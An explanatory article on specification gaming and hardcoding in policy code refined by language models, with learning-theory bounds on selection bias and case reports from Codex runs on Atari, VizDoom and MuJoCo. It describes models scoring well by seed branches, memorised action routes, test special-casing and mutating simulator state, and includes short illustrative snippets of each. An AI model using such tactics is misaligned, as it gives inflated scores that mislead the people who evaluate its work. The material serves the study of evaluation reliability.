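# Specification gaming and hardcoding in policy code refined by language models

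## How a language model refines policy code, and what counts as gaming

Policy code is a program that plays a game or steers a simulated robot. At each moment it takes in a description of the situation and returns the next action. Programmers have long written such controllers by hand. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too, and a model can revise its program over many rounds, seeing each version's score before writing the next. The finished program runs without a language model.

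Some revised programs score well for the wrong reason. A program may store the moves that happened to win the few games used to score it, depend on a number that works on only one map, or exploit a bug in the simulated world. This is usually called specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure while failing to do what the measure's designers intended. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses the near-synonym "reward hacking" and connects it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

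### One small game

In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, a ball bounces around the screen, a paddle slides along the bottom edge, and a wall of bricks fills the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. The game ends when the ball drops past the paddle.

The simulator, also called the environment, is the program that keeps track of the ball, the paddle and the bricks. It advances in small time steps and gives the player an observation at each one. The observation may be the picture on the screen, the raw contents of the console's memory (128 bytes on the Atari), or a list of objects with their positions and speeds. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of objects for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The player responds with an action (left, right or stay). The policy is the rule that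 turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from the first ball to the end, and the return is the total reward collected in it.

Suppose the simulator picks the ball's starting column and direction at random, since a game that always opened the same way would be a poor test. The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same opening. Suppose also that nothing else in the game is random. The simulator is then deterministic, meaning that the same seed and the same actions reproduce the same episode exactly. Researchers like this because it makes experiments repeatable, but it also means that a list of moves that wins once under seed 7 will win every time under seed 7.

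The designers want a policy π that does well on average over all possible openings. They can only measure an average over some finite set D of seeds:

score(π) = (1/|D|) × Σ return(π, s), summed over the seeds s in D

A program can raise this sum without raising the average over all openings.

### The refinement loop

In the refinement loop, a language model writes policy code, gets feedback from running it, and rewrites it. Published versions differ in detail but follow the same order of steps.

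The model first writes a program from a prompt. Gallego prints the full prompts for two grid games in which ten agents, all running the same code, gather apples. The prompts give the rules of the game, the variables the program may read (positions, walls, which apples are ripe), some path-finding helpers, the exact form the function must take, and a short working example that walks to the nearest apple. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) give the model a description of the observations and actions and the source code of the reward function, but not the rules for how the world changes from step to step. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) instead start the model from a valid but weak program.

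Gallego then validates the code with a syntax check that rejects dangerous operations, such as file and network access, followed by a 50-step run to catch crashes. If either check fails, the model receives the error message and gets up to three attempts. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) run the program in a sandbox, where it can do no damage, and give crashing code the lowest possible score.

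The evaluator then runs the surviving program on development seeds, whose results can influence the code. There are usually few of these seeds. Gallego evaluates on five, and Guo and colleagues average over ten episodes. The model receives the results as feedback and writes a new version.

The last step in the loop is choosing which version to keep. Zheng and colleagues replace the current best only with a valid candidate whose mean score on the development seeds is strictly higher. When the budget runs out, they freeze the winner and score it on held-out seeds used only for this. Their development seeds count up from 0 and their test seeds from 10,000. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill sample ten candidates a round and show the model only the best one, along with the best from every earlier round. Guo and colleagues keep a population of ten programs and pick the parents of the next generation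 by score. All these rules select on scores without checking how a program got them, so they can accept a memorised route as readily as a better prediction of the ball's landing point.

### What the model sees between rounds

The simplest feedback is the return alone, which may not be enough for a model to identify what to fix. In one of Gallego's games, apples grow only while some agents clean a river. Too few cleaners can produce the same reward as too many, though the two faults need opposite corrections. Gallego therefore compares reward-only feedback with feedback that also includes measures such as equality between agents.

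Logs and execution traces give much more information, because they record the positions, actions and rewards of actual steps. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Kuang and colleagues cut the trace to 400 steps in Pong, 300 in Breakout and 15 in Space Invaders, and add a sentence of advice that changes with the score. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) treats the length of the trace, the number of separate trials per update and the starting code as design choices. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill have the model write its own function for summarising an episode.

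A coding agent has even wider access because it can run commands and open files. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) let OpenAI's Codex probe the game, record its trials, make videos and inspect the failures in them. Such an agent could also open the simulator's source code, so Weng's instructions for a large batch of Atari games forbade reading the environment's source or tests, details of the game cartridge's program, or hidden state. Test results are the last channel of information. Weng recommends turning old successes into regression tests, which check that a new edit has not broken what used to work, and warns that a policy can learn to exploit a test that is too narrow.

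Each channel gives the model more to copy. If the model sees only the return, it can tell only whether a change helped. A trace contains a sequence of moves that the model can paste into the program. The simulator's source contains the code that builds each level, along with any bugs.

Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a game-playing agent, instead usually represents the policy as a neural network, a large set of numbers that together turn an observation into an action. The network that Guo and colleagues trained for comparison has about 10,000 of these numbers. The algorithm plays many episodes and, after each batch, adjusts the numbers slightly to make rewarded actions more likely. It starts from random numbers and learns only from its observations and rewards. A language model starts with extensive knowledge from its training text, possibly including the game's documentation,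 and can replace the whole strategy in a single edit. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their comparison of the two methods intentionally asymmetric.

A network can memorise too, but its memory is spread over thousands of numbers, whereas a program's memory is often in a line that a reader can identify. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can only submit actions. Gallego's programs also receive the live environment object, which gives them a way to get a high score that a network does not have.

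### Five forms of gaming

Each of the following snippets would sit inside a policy for the simplified Breakout.

A branch on the seed gives particular episodes their own treatment:

```
if seed == 7: target_x = 112
else:         target_x = predict_landing(ball)
```

A program can hardcode behavior for a particular seed even though the seed rarely appears in the observation. If the ball starts in column 41 only under seed 7, then `if first_ball_x == 41` has the same effect as checking for seed 7, but looks less like hardcoding. Zheng and colleagues explicitly ban lookup tables indexed by seed.

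An open-loop replay is a fixed list of actions played back without looking at the observations:

```
ROUTE = [LEFT, LEFT, STAY, RIGHT, ...]
return ROUTE[t]        # t counts the steps; the ball plays no part
```

It works because the simulator is deterministic, and it fails under sticky actions, a setting in which the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action.

A constant can tie the program to one layout or one observation size:

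```
RIGHT_WALL = 152
if ball_x >= RIGHT_WALL: ball_dx = -ball_dx
```

Kuang and colleagues left the position of the wall out of the prompt, and the model inferred x = 152 from the ball's movements in the traces. That value is correct in standard Breakout, but on a wider screen the same line would predict a bounce where there is no wall. Gallego's listings show both general and hardcoded rules in programs from the same study. One program divides the map into strips by computing `env.width / env.n_agents`, which adapts to any map and any number of agents. Another has a table that lists agents 0, 1, 5 and 6 as the only ones that may ever clean the river, which suits a team of ten but few other settings.

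Use of a simulator quirk means playing for a bug. Suppose the simplified game counts a brick twice whenever the paddle pushes against the left wall as the ball lands:

```
if ball_lands_next_step and paddle_x == 0: return LEFT
else: return move_towards(0)
```

Every action here is legal, and an odd but legitimate tactic can look much the same. Good Breakout players cut a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall, and Kuang and colleagues built that aim into their starting code. The tunnel is legitimate because it follows from the rules of the game, while the double count is an accident of the programming.

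Environment mutation is policy code changing the simulator's internal state instead of acting through its permitted actions:

```
env.ball_pos[:] = (paddle_x, paddle_y - 1)
return STAY
```

The ball now never drops. Gallego says his validator accepts code like this because the program has to read arrays such as the agents' positions, the syntax check cannot distinguish reads from writes, and nothing verifies the state between the policy's turn and the simulator's next step.

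When the feedback is a test suite, the counterpart of these tricks is special-casing: code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the task. Suppose one test checks that a ball at a certain position and speed will land at column 112:

```
if ball == (40, 90, 3, 2): return 112
return 0
```

The test passes and the function predicts nothing.

### Gaming, hardcoding and overfitting

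Specification gaming, hardcoding and overfitting are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Specification gaming concerns the gap between a measure and the purpose it is meant to serve. Hardcoding means writing values or branches into the program that hold only for particular episodes, layouts or settings. Overfitting, in its ordinary statistical sense, is the gap between a program's score on the data that shaped it and its score on fresh data.

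A program that branches on the seed is hardcoding, overfitting and gaming at once, but each can also occur without the others. Weng's Breakout program changes its behaviour once the score reaches 432, when the first wall of bricks has gone. That is hardcoding, since 432 is specific to one arrangement of bricks, but it is a legitimate way to get a high score in that game, which was the aim. Suppose instead that a program's paddle ignores errors smaller than three pixels, and the model changes three to four because four did slightly better on five seeds. If the gain was luck, the program has overfitted a little, but it has no branch for any particular episode, and few people would call it gaming. Environment mutation can be gaming without hardcoding or overfitting. The two lines that pin the ball above the paddle contain no memorised value and work on every seed, so the held-out score matches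 the development score, yet the program is plainly gaming.

Selection bias can also make a score too high even when the code has no fault, because picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates the result.

None of these definitions mentions the model's motive. A model that pastes in a winning route may only be trying to raise the score in its prompt, and the program is the same either way. Gaming does depend on what the designers intended, and classification gets difficult because they often don't state it.

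### Three questions for borderline code

Does the program use information outside the permitted interface? Does it key on something that identifies an episode rather than a feature of the task? Does its score collapse when an incidental detail changes? The five forms give different patterns of answers:

| Form | Outside the interface? | Keys on an episode? | When does the score collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
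| Branch on the seed | Yes if it reads the seed, no if it recognises the first frame | Yes | On new seeds |
| Open-loop replay | No | Yes, the list fits one opening | On new seeds, or when the simulator repeats an action |
| Layout constant | No | No | On a different layout or screen size |
| Simulator quirk | No, unless the model found the bug in forbidden source code | No | When someone fixes the bug |
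| Environment mutation | Yes | No | When the evaluator protects the simulator's state |

No single test catches every kind of gaming. Fresh seeds expose only the branch and the replay. A layout constant shows up in a changed environment, meaning a test in which the layout, size, observation range or dynamics differ from those used in development. Mutation may go undetected even there.

A program that contains the rule behind the maps is hard to classify as gaming or not. In a hypothetical maze game, every seed builds a new maze and the player sees only the neighbouring squares, but the maze generator happens to always put the exit on the bottom row. A refined policy that heads straight down and then searches sideways beats every policy that explores evenly.

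Whether the model used forbidden information depends on where the rule came from, which the program's text doesn't show. The model might have read the generator's source against instructions, noticed the pattern in the traces, just as it can find a wall at x = 152, or remembered the game from its training text. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill saw something close to the last case in a maze task, where the model, with no internet access, reproduced the standard layout from the published documentation. They treated that as a leak and drew a new maze. In their randomly generated grid worlds, by contrast, the observation includes the whole board, and they were pleased to find policies that run a planning algorithm over it.

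The policy does not special-case particular episodes, since its rule applies to every maze. People disagree about whether it exploits incidental details. Its score holds up on new seeds but falls with a different maze generator. If the task is to do well in this game, the generator is part of the game and the rule is a skill. A neural network trained on thousands of these mazes would probably also learn to favour the bottom row, and hardly anyone would call that cheating. But if the designers randomised the mazes to measure exploration, a policy that skips half the exploring defeats their purpose.

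A benchmark's stated purpose can help determine whether a program is gaming it. Zheng and colleagues include FrozenLake, a walk across a grid of ice with holes in it, in their benchmark, and they describe it and similar tasks as planning on known maps. A program that stores the position of every hole therefore does what they asked, though the same program would be useless as evidence in a test of exploration. The bottom-row rule is hardcoding under either purpose because it holds for only one generator. Whether it is also gaming depends on whether the designers counted the generator as part of the task, and their answer is more credible if they gave it before they saw the score.

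## Why refinement on few episodes rewards memorisation

A refinement loop picks its program by average return on the development seeds. This average can exceed the program's true value, its average return over all possible seeds, because the program was lucky or has stored answers to the development seeds. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) starts from the fact that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples but behave differently on unseen ones.

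### The best of 64 equal programs

Suppose a loop writes 64 programs that all have the same true value μ. Returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of σ = 100, and the evaluator scores each program by its average return over n = 5 independent episodes. The standard error of this average is σ/√n = 100/√5 ≈ 45. Program k therefore scores about μ + 45·Z_k, where Z_k is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that these errors are independent and normally distributed.

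The loop keeps the largest score. If Φ(z) is the probability that one such error falls below z, the probability that all K errors do is Φ(z)^K. Averaging the largest error over that distribution gives

κ_K = ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

where φ is the bell curve itself. Numerical integration gives κ_64 ≈ 2.34, so the winner looks better than it is by 2.34 × 44.7 ≈ 105 points on average. None of the 64 edits improved anything, yet the log shows a gain of 105. Reaching 64 candidates is easy: at ten candidates a round, the number Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill sampled, a loop passes it in the seventh round.

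This figure assumes independent errors, which makes it an upper estimate for many loops. Candidates usually face the same seeds, so an easy set of openings raises all their scores and does not affect which one wins. If three quarters of the variance in a five-episode score came from the seeds' difficulty, the remaining error would be half as large and the bias would fall to about 52 points. Programs also differ in true value, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026) show in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this share is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread of true values and e is the independent error. If s and e are both 45 points, the winner scores about 148 above the average candidate, and half of that lead is real.

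Running the winner on 100 fresh episodes removes the 105-point bias. These episodes were not used to select it, so its new score averages μ, with a standard error of 10. Running all 64 programs on 100 episodes each and reporting the best score would take 6,400 episodes and bring back a bias of 23 points.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks. The loops kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small, reused set of questions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals were real improvements. The final score on the reused set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These loops refined instructions rather than policy code, but most refinement loops use the same rule for keeping a change.

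### A bound from program length

The calculation above assumes that the model writes each of the 64 programs without seeing how the others performed. This assumption fails when the model reads the last version's failures before writing the next. A result from learning theory covers any search method, because it depends on the length of the final program instead of the number of candidates.

Let R be the range of returns (highest possible minus lowest), n the number of independently drawn seeds, L the program's length in bits under some fixed code, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every program at once:

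true return ≥ measured return − R · sqrt( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The idea goes back to *Occam's Razor* (Blumer et al., 1987), which showed that a method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also a method for learning. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) gives the form used here for any loss between 0 and 1, and credits it to McAllester's 1998 paper. Subtracting a return from the maximum and dividing by R turns it into such a loss.

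For a single program chosen before the seeds are drawn, the probability that its measured return exceeds its true return by more than εR is at most exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. We allow each program of length L a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L), and solving exp(−2nε²) = δ · 2^(−L) for ε gives the square root in the bound. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the terms 2^(−L) sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so the probability that the bound fails for at least one program is at most δ.

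The guarantee holds for all programs simultaneously, so it covers the program the loop kept, however the loop found it. It still holds if the model reads every trace or, as McAllester notes, stops before completing the search.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) stresses that the code that defines L must be fixed before anyone sees the seeds. Otherwise someone could find a winning route and then design a code that represents it with the single bit 0. L would then be 1, and the formula would give a guarantee for a memorised list after a few hundred episodes. The proof fails in this case because the route's allowance was set after the result was known.

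When a language model supplies the code, a program to which the model assigns probability p has a length of log2(1/p) bits. Chan and Cotterell measure programs this way, and *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) does the same for prompts. The method is sound if the model has no information about the seeds. But researchers often use the same conventional seeds (Zheng and colleagues number their development seeds from 0), and a model whose training text contained solutions for them may assign high probability to a program that stores a route. The program's length L is then small because the solutions were in the training text, so a small L is not evidence that the program will work on other seeds.

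Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, address the same problem for image benchmarks. They measure a model's length by the description needed by an imaginary expert who has been asleep since the test set was created, and so can't know any technique that became popular by doing well on it. For policy code, the simplest safeguard is to draw the seeds at random after the model's training ends. Counting the characters in the source file also works, provided the file doesn't import the route from elsewhere. Python's syntax doesn't depend on the Breakout seeds, so a stored route takes up its full length whatever the model knew.

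### The length of a memorised route

One Atari program in *Learning Beyond Gradients* is essentially a fixed list of 86 macro-actions, each a move held for some time. Assume that a macro-action is one of 18 joystick actions combined with one of 64 durations. It then takes log2(18 × 64) ≈ 10.17 bits, and the whole list takes about 875. To guarantee a gap below 0.1R at δ = 0.05, the number of episodes must be

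n = (875 × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 609 / 0.02 ≈ 30,500

Each extra bit costs about 35 episodes at this precision.

| Program | Length in bits | Episodes needed for a gap below 0.1R |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen before the seeds were drawn | 0 | 150 |
| One of 65,536 listed policies | 16 | 700 |
| Route of 86 macro-actions | 875 | 30,500 |
| 1,000 characters of source code, 8 bits each | 8,000 | 277,000 |

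The last row might be an honest Breakout controller that predicts the ball's landing point, and it needs nine times as many episodes as the memorised route. The bound depends only on length, so it can't be used to identify which of the two has memorised anything. It also doesn't predict that either will fail on new seeds, because 30,500 episodes are enough for the guarantee but a program may generalise well after five. Below about 305 episodes, the route's penalty is larger than R and the bound guarantees nothing.

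Langford proves that nobody can tighten the bound much without extra information about the problem, since there are constructed problems where the gap is about that large. He also says that such bounds are often too loose to be useful in practice. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a result consistent with this looseness. A program selected on 60 examples held up better on unseen tool-use tasks than the average candidate in its pool, although selection on so few examples could have favoured a program that fit those examples and did badly elsewhere. The paper calls one program on one benchmark thin evidence.

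The bound is more useful for showing how the penalty changes as seeds are added. A rule that predicts the ball's landing point stays the same length for any number of seeds n, so its penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A program that stores an answer for each seed gets longer with every seed, so its penalty does not shrink at that rate.

### Stored answers

Suppose a game hides an exit on the left or the right, with equal probability, and nothing the player sees reveals which. Each seed has a recognisable first frame. A policy can achieve at most a 50% success rate on new seeds.

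A loop with 20 development seeds can still reach 100%. The first program goes left everywhere. The second goes right on the first seed only, and the model keeps the change if the score rises by 1/20 and reverts it otherwise. It then does the same for each remaining seed, so after 21 evaluations the program contains the correct answer for all 20. If the model wrote 21 programs of random guesses without looking at any scores, the best would reach about 70%. With traces, the model needs even fewer evaluations, because a trace shows the exit on every seed where the policy found it.

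A score inflated by luck tends to drop when the evaluator reruns the program with new random numbers. A program that stores answers gets exactly the same score every time on the same seeds, so repeating the evaluation makes the result look more reliable. The inflation from luck also grows slowly with the number of candidates, while stored answers can raise the score to the maximum.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) is an original source for the theory of this problem, called adaptive analysis, in which each new hypothesis depends on earlier results from the same data. According to Arora and Zhang, the worst error for t models and N test points grows like sqrt(log t / N) if the models are fixed in advance, but can grow like sqrt(t / N) if each model may depend on the results of earlier ones. In the second case, the test set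 is worthless once t exceeds N, which happens after five rounds with a development set of five seeds.

The length bound holds for the hidden-exit program. For nearly every pattern of exits, storing the answers takes at least one bit per seed, so L is at least n and the penalty stays above R · sqrt(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59R however many seeds there are. With R = 1 and a perfect measured score, the lower bound on the true success rate is therefore at most 0.41, which is consistent with the actual rate of 0.50.

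Using fewer episodes also increases the reward for each memorised answer. A branch that affects one seed can raise the average score by at most R/n, where R is the range of possible episode scores and n is the number of seeds. This limit is a fifth of the range with five seeds and a thousandth with 1,000. When one episode in five goes badly, a model looking for the edit that raises its score most will often gain more by fixing that episode than by improving the policy generally.

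Dwork and colleagues also offer a way to limit how much the model can store. If everything it learns from the seeds fits in k bits, it could have seen at most 2^k histories. Once its own random choices are fixed, it could have produced at most 2^k final programs, so k can replace L in the bound. A loop that returned only "keep" or "reject" for 64 rounds would reveal 64 bits, and about 2,400 episodes would guarantee a gap below 0.1R for any resulting program, however long. But the model would no longer see why a version failed, since showing it even one trace would use far more than 64 bits.

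Reuse is not always harmful. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) fix the random numbers in advance and reuse them for every policy, so that they can compare policies exactly. They trained a controller for a simulated bicycle on just 30 fixed sequences of random numbers. The controller used only 15 hand-chosen features of the bicycle's state and one set of weights for each of two actions, so it had little capacity to memorise answers. They tested ten controllers on 50 rides each, and the longest route to a goal one kilometre away was about 1.07 km. Arora and Zhang also cite a study of a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of substantial overfitting to reused test sets. However, Kaggle contestants normally receive only a score, while a refinement loop often returns the whole episode.

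### Remedies and their costs

**Simplification** reduces L. For a program of 125 characters (1,000 bits) scored on 1,000 seeds, deleting the 28-character branch `if seed == 7: target_x = 112` lowers the penalty from 0.59R to 0.52R. The branch affects only one seed, so it can't have added more than 0.001R to the measured return. McAllester's version of the rule is to choose the program with the best measured result after subtracting the penalty.

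The theory supports limiting the number of bits in a program, and code that looks simple can still contain many bits. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that the proofs work because there are few short programs. They would work equally well for a small set of long, complicated programs fixed in advance. Ng and Jordan construct an extreme case, a one-move game that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the player does. They wrote its simulator so that each of infinitely many actions loses on a different half of the random numbers. For any finite set of seeds, some action wins on all of them. A program that always plays that action needs only a single `return` statement and scores perfectly on those seeds, but its true value is zero. The memorised information is in the action's number, which may be very long.

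Simplification also works less well when it is checked on the same seeds. Weng instructed the Atari agent to simplify the code after every new best score and confirm that the score had not dropped. That batch of runs still produced the 86-macro-action route. Removing a necessary move from the route lowers the score on the seed it was built for, so the check keeps the memorised moves. The same check can also lead the model to remove good code. A rule for a situation that arises once in 200 episodes will usually have no effect on five seeds, so a model told to keep only code that affects the score will delete it.

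Drawing fresh seeds each round makes memorised answers useless, and a simulator can supply unlimited seeds, unlike a collection of photographs. The evaluator has to rerun the current best program on each new set, which roughly doubles the episodes in a loop that tries one candidate a round. A harmful edit can still pass by chance. If an edit lowers the true score by 45 points and the comparison has a standard error of 45 points, the edit will look like an improvement about one time in six, with an average apparent gain of 24 points in those cases. Hu and Tang show that a loop fed with slightly harmful proposals can get steadily worse on fresh sets while every accepted change appears to be a gain. Redrawing the questions each round did not improve the final result in the one setting they tried, with three runs.

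**A sealed final test** on held-out seeds removes the length term from the bound, since the frozen program can't depend on them, and 150 episodes give the guarantee that would take 30,500 development episodes for the memorised route. These episodes can't guide refinement, and the guarantee holds for only one use. If a loop uses the test to choose a program, the test becomes a development set. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) selects parents on training accuracy, but it saves the best program from each of 25 generations by holdout accuracy and returns the best of those. Its holdout score is therefore the best of many, which biases it upward.

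Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout so that one holdout set can safely answer many questions. It compares a program's development score with its holdout score and reports only that they agree or, if they don't, returns a number with noise added. A small sealed test is unbiased but can still be imprecise. In Hu and Tang's loops, testing on 64 never-used questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

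## Case reports of seed branches and memorised routes

A refinement loop will keep a stored answer if the model happens to write one. Most of the evidence on whether models write them unprompted comes from developers who noticed examples in their own runs and chose to report them. These case reports can show that it happens and what it looks like in code, but not how often it happens, because developers seldom read every program their loop produced and have little reason to count the ones without stored answers.

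The fullest case report is *Learning Beyond Gradients*, which Jiayi Weng published in May 2026. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library of game environments, and wanted to check that the games still behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every check took too much compute, so Weng asked Codex, using GPT-5.4, to write rule-based players. They played far better than Weng expected. The work then grew to include robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the first-person shooter VizDoom, and the standard set of Atari games.

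### The rules of the Atari batch

In the Atari batch, Codex worked on 57 games, with three runs per game in each of two observation modes (console memory and screen image), for 342 runs in all. Every run started from the same written instructions, and no human gave hints or looked at intermediate results. Besides the bans on source code, tests and hidden state, the instructions ruled out neural networks and limited the image-mode programs to the observations that the environment returned. Every simulator step, including debugging steps, counted towards the run's total. Each run had a budget of 20 million frames, and the agent was told not to stop just because its score had levelled off.

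These rules restrict where a program may get its information. As Weng summarises them, they don't forbid a branch on the seed or a fixed list of moves, and a route that the agent found by playing the game uses no forbidden source. The instructions also fixed the simulator's settings, including sticky actions at 0, so the simulator never repeated an action by chance.

### Replay in deterministic Atari games

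A reinforcement-learning researcher interviewed in Weights & Biases' *Tim & Heinrich* remarked that the Atari games Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge are the same every time, so a player can basically memorise a winning sequence of actions. Researchers who use Atari games to test learning have tried to prevent this by adding randomness. A common method is to begin each episode with up to 30 random actions, but everything after them is still deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a review of the many ways researchers scored agents on the main Atari simulator, introduced sticky actions, which add randomness throughout the episode.

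The choice of setting became controversial in 2018 with Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to earlier game states to explore further from them. According to the blog post *go explore* (2018), its reported results relied on resetting the simulator to a saved state or on replaying a memorised sequence of actions in a deterministic game. Its scores came from episodes with only random opening actions, but its developers compared them with the best earlier results, which came from games that also had sticky actions.

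Researchers still differ on whether to use sticky actions. The game programmer John Carmack, in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, calls them important for preventing exploitation of the simulator, and regrets that results on Atari 100k, a benchmark for learning quickly, come from deterministic games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses sticky actions in its experiments on ten difficult games, including Montezuma's Revenge. Weng's sticky-action setting of 0 is therefore not unusual, but it lets a memorised route get a full score.

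### Eighty-six moves in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge the player climbs through rooms full of traps and must do many things right before scoring anything. In a separate experiment, Codex first tried searching a graph of game states, which reduced the distance to the first key from 72 to 28 but scored no points. Later, one of the unattended runs in the Atari batch scored 400. Weng describes the program behind this score as essentially a route of 86 macro-actions, played back on seed 10001 over 1,769 steps, or about half a minute of play. The winning entry in the log is labelled a repaired replay, so the agent seems to have patched a stored route until it worked.

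Suppose the simulator had repeated the previous action with probability 0.25. A repeat matters only when the joystick changes position. If each macro-action holds the joystick in one position, the route contains 85 changes. About 21 of them would take effect at least one frame late, and the probability that none would is 0.75^85, or roughly one in 40 billion. Many of the late moves would be harmless, but a program that doesn't use the screen as input can't correct the others. After a missed jump, it would continue with moves meant for another part of the room.

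Weng does not report running the route with sticky actions or on another seed. If the seed changes only the first few frames, the route could succeed on several other seeds and look like a general policy in a test with fresh seeds. Sticky actions would be a more demanding test.

Weng warns readers not to take the route for a general Montezuma policy. Weng blames the form of the program, because ordinary if-else rules are bad at expressing long, precisely timed sequences and at recovering when a step fails. That may explain why Codex did not find a reactive policy for this game. But the replay remained the run's best result because programs were kept by score, and it scored 400 while the alternatives scored less.

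### Removed branches in VizDoom

D3 Battle is a VizDoom scenario in which the player fights monsters and collects ammunition and health packs. The final program finds monsters, items and doorways by their colours on the screen, and it reads public game variables such as health and kill count. Weng mentions in passing that early versions used map access, object information and seed-specific branches, but the final version has none of these.

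Map access and object information give a program facts that a player looking at the screen would not have. The seed branches are a clear case of hardcoding, which nobody had asked for. But Weng doesn't print the branches, give the scores of the versions that contained them, or explain who removed them and why, so we can't tell whether the branches made much difference to the score or whether Codex would have kept them if left alone.

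An easier scenario, D1 Basic, gives some idea of how much extra information can raise the score. The program has to pick up a medical kit at the right moment. Weng began with a policy that could read object information, to find out how high the score could go, and it averaged about 1.01 over ten seeds. After Weng removed that information, the version that relies on the screen and the health variable averaged 0.944, and its worst episode scored 0.29.

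The final D3 program averaged 557 over ten seeds, with scores from 440 to 715 and a standard error of about 29 points. The development loop also ran ten seeds in parallel and recorded them on video so that Codex could study the failures. If these were the same ten seeds, 557 is a development score even though the seed branches were removed. The clean-up would leave in a colour threshold that happens to separate monsters from walls in those ten episodes, because the threshold does not mention a seed and looks like ordinary image processing.

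### Thresholds in Breakout

The Breakout program improved through a series of small rules, each containing particular numbers. The version that scored 387 returned the ball reliably but got stuck in a cycle in which the ball repeated the same path and hit no new bricks. Codex found the cycle by looking at the video and the last few dozen steps of the trace. It added a rule that, after 1,024 steps without a reward, makes the paddle meet the ball up to 12 pixels off target, which sends the ball onto a new path. The score rose to 507. The next rule made the paddle aim only three steps ahead when chasing a fast, low ball, and the score rose to 839.

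At that point the rule for breaking cycles had itself become a problem, because it pulled the paddle away from the ball when only a few bricks remained. Codex wrote a late-game exception, which in simplified form is

```
if score >= 432:
    offset = offset * min(steps_until_ball_arrives / 8, 1)
```

so the deliberate error shrinks to nothing as the ball approaches. Together with a two-pixel correction for the paddle's delayed response, this brought the score to 864, the maximum.

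The number 432, the points for clearing the first wall of bricks, is hardcoded, but a human expert would also know that the game changes at that score. Unlike the Montezuma route, the rules depend on where the ball is, and none of the numbers identifies an episode.

The number 432 was also partly unnecessary. Codex later rewrote the program to work from the screen image instead of the console's memory. This version scored 310, then 428, and then 864 once Codex let the late-game exception apply from the start of the game. The program could shrink its deliberate error near the paddle at any score, so the condition probably reflected when Codex first noticed the problem more than anything about Breakout. Deleting a suspicious condition and rerunning the program is an easy way to test whether the program needs it.

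It is harder to tell how much of the program is specific to a simulator without sticky actions. The ball can repeat its path forever only if both the game and the player are deterministic, so the cycle that held the score at 387 might have broken by itself if the simulator had repeated actions at random. The two-pixel correction assumes that the paddle always responds one step late, but sticky actions would make the delay vary. The program might recover from most such errors because it tracks the ball, but Weng reports no test of this.

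### Seeds behind the headline scores

*Learning Beyond Gradients* includes commands for reproducing the main results, and with the accompanying text they reveal how many episodes stand behind each score.

| Program | Reported score | Episodes behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 1, on seed 0 |
| Breakout, intermediate versions | 387, 507 and 839 | 1 each, on seed 0 |
| Breakout, final version | 864 | 3 |
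| Montezuma's Revenge | 400 | 1, on seed 10001 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 6,005.5 | 5, starting at seed 0 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot | 11,836.7 | 5, on seeds 100 to 104 |
| VizDoom D1 Basic | 0.944 | 10, starting at seed 0 |
| VizDoom D3 Battle | 557 | 10 |

Three perfect games of Breakout are good evidence that the program plays well, but only weak evidence that it always plays perfectly. A program that gets the maximum score in 40% of its games would get it three times in a row about 6% of the time.

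Ant is the only case where we can use Weng's figures to compare a logged record with a wider check. The log's best entry is a single episode that scored 6,146.2. When Weng ran five episodes, the average was 6,005.5. The logged record was the best of the five, and the other four averaged about 3% less. A memorised sequence of joint movements would probably have done much worse when the starting position changed, so the small drop suggests a controller that reacts to the robot's state.

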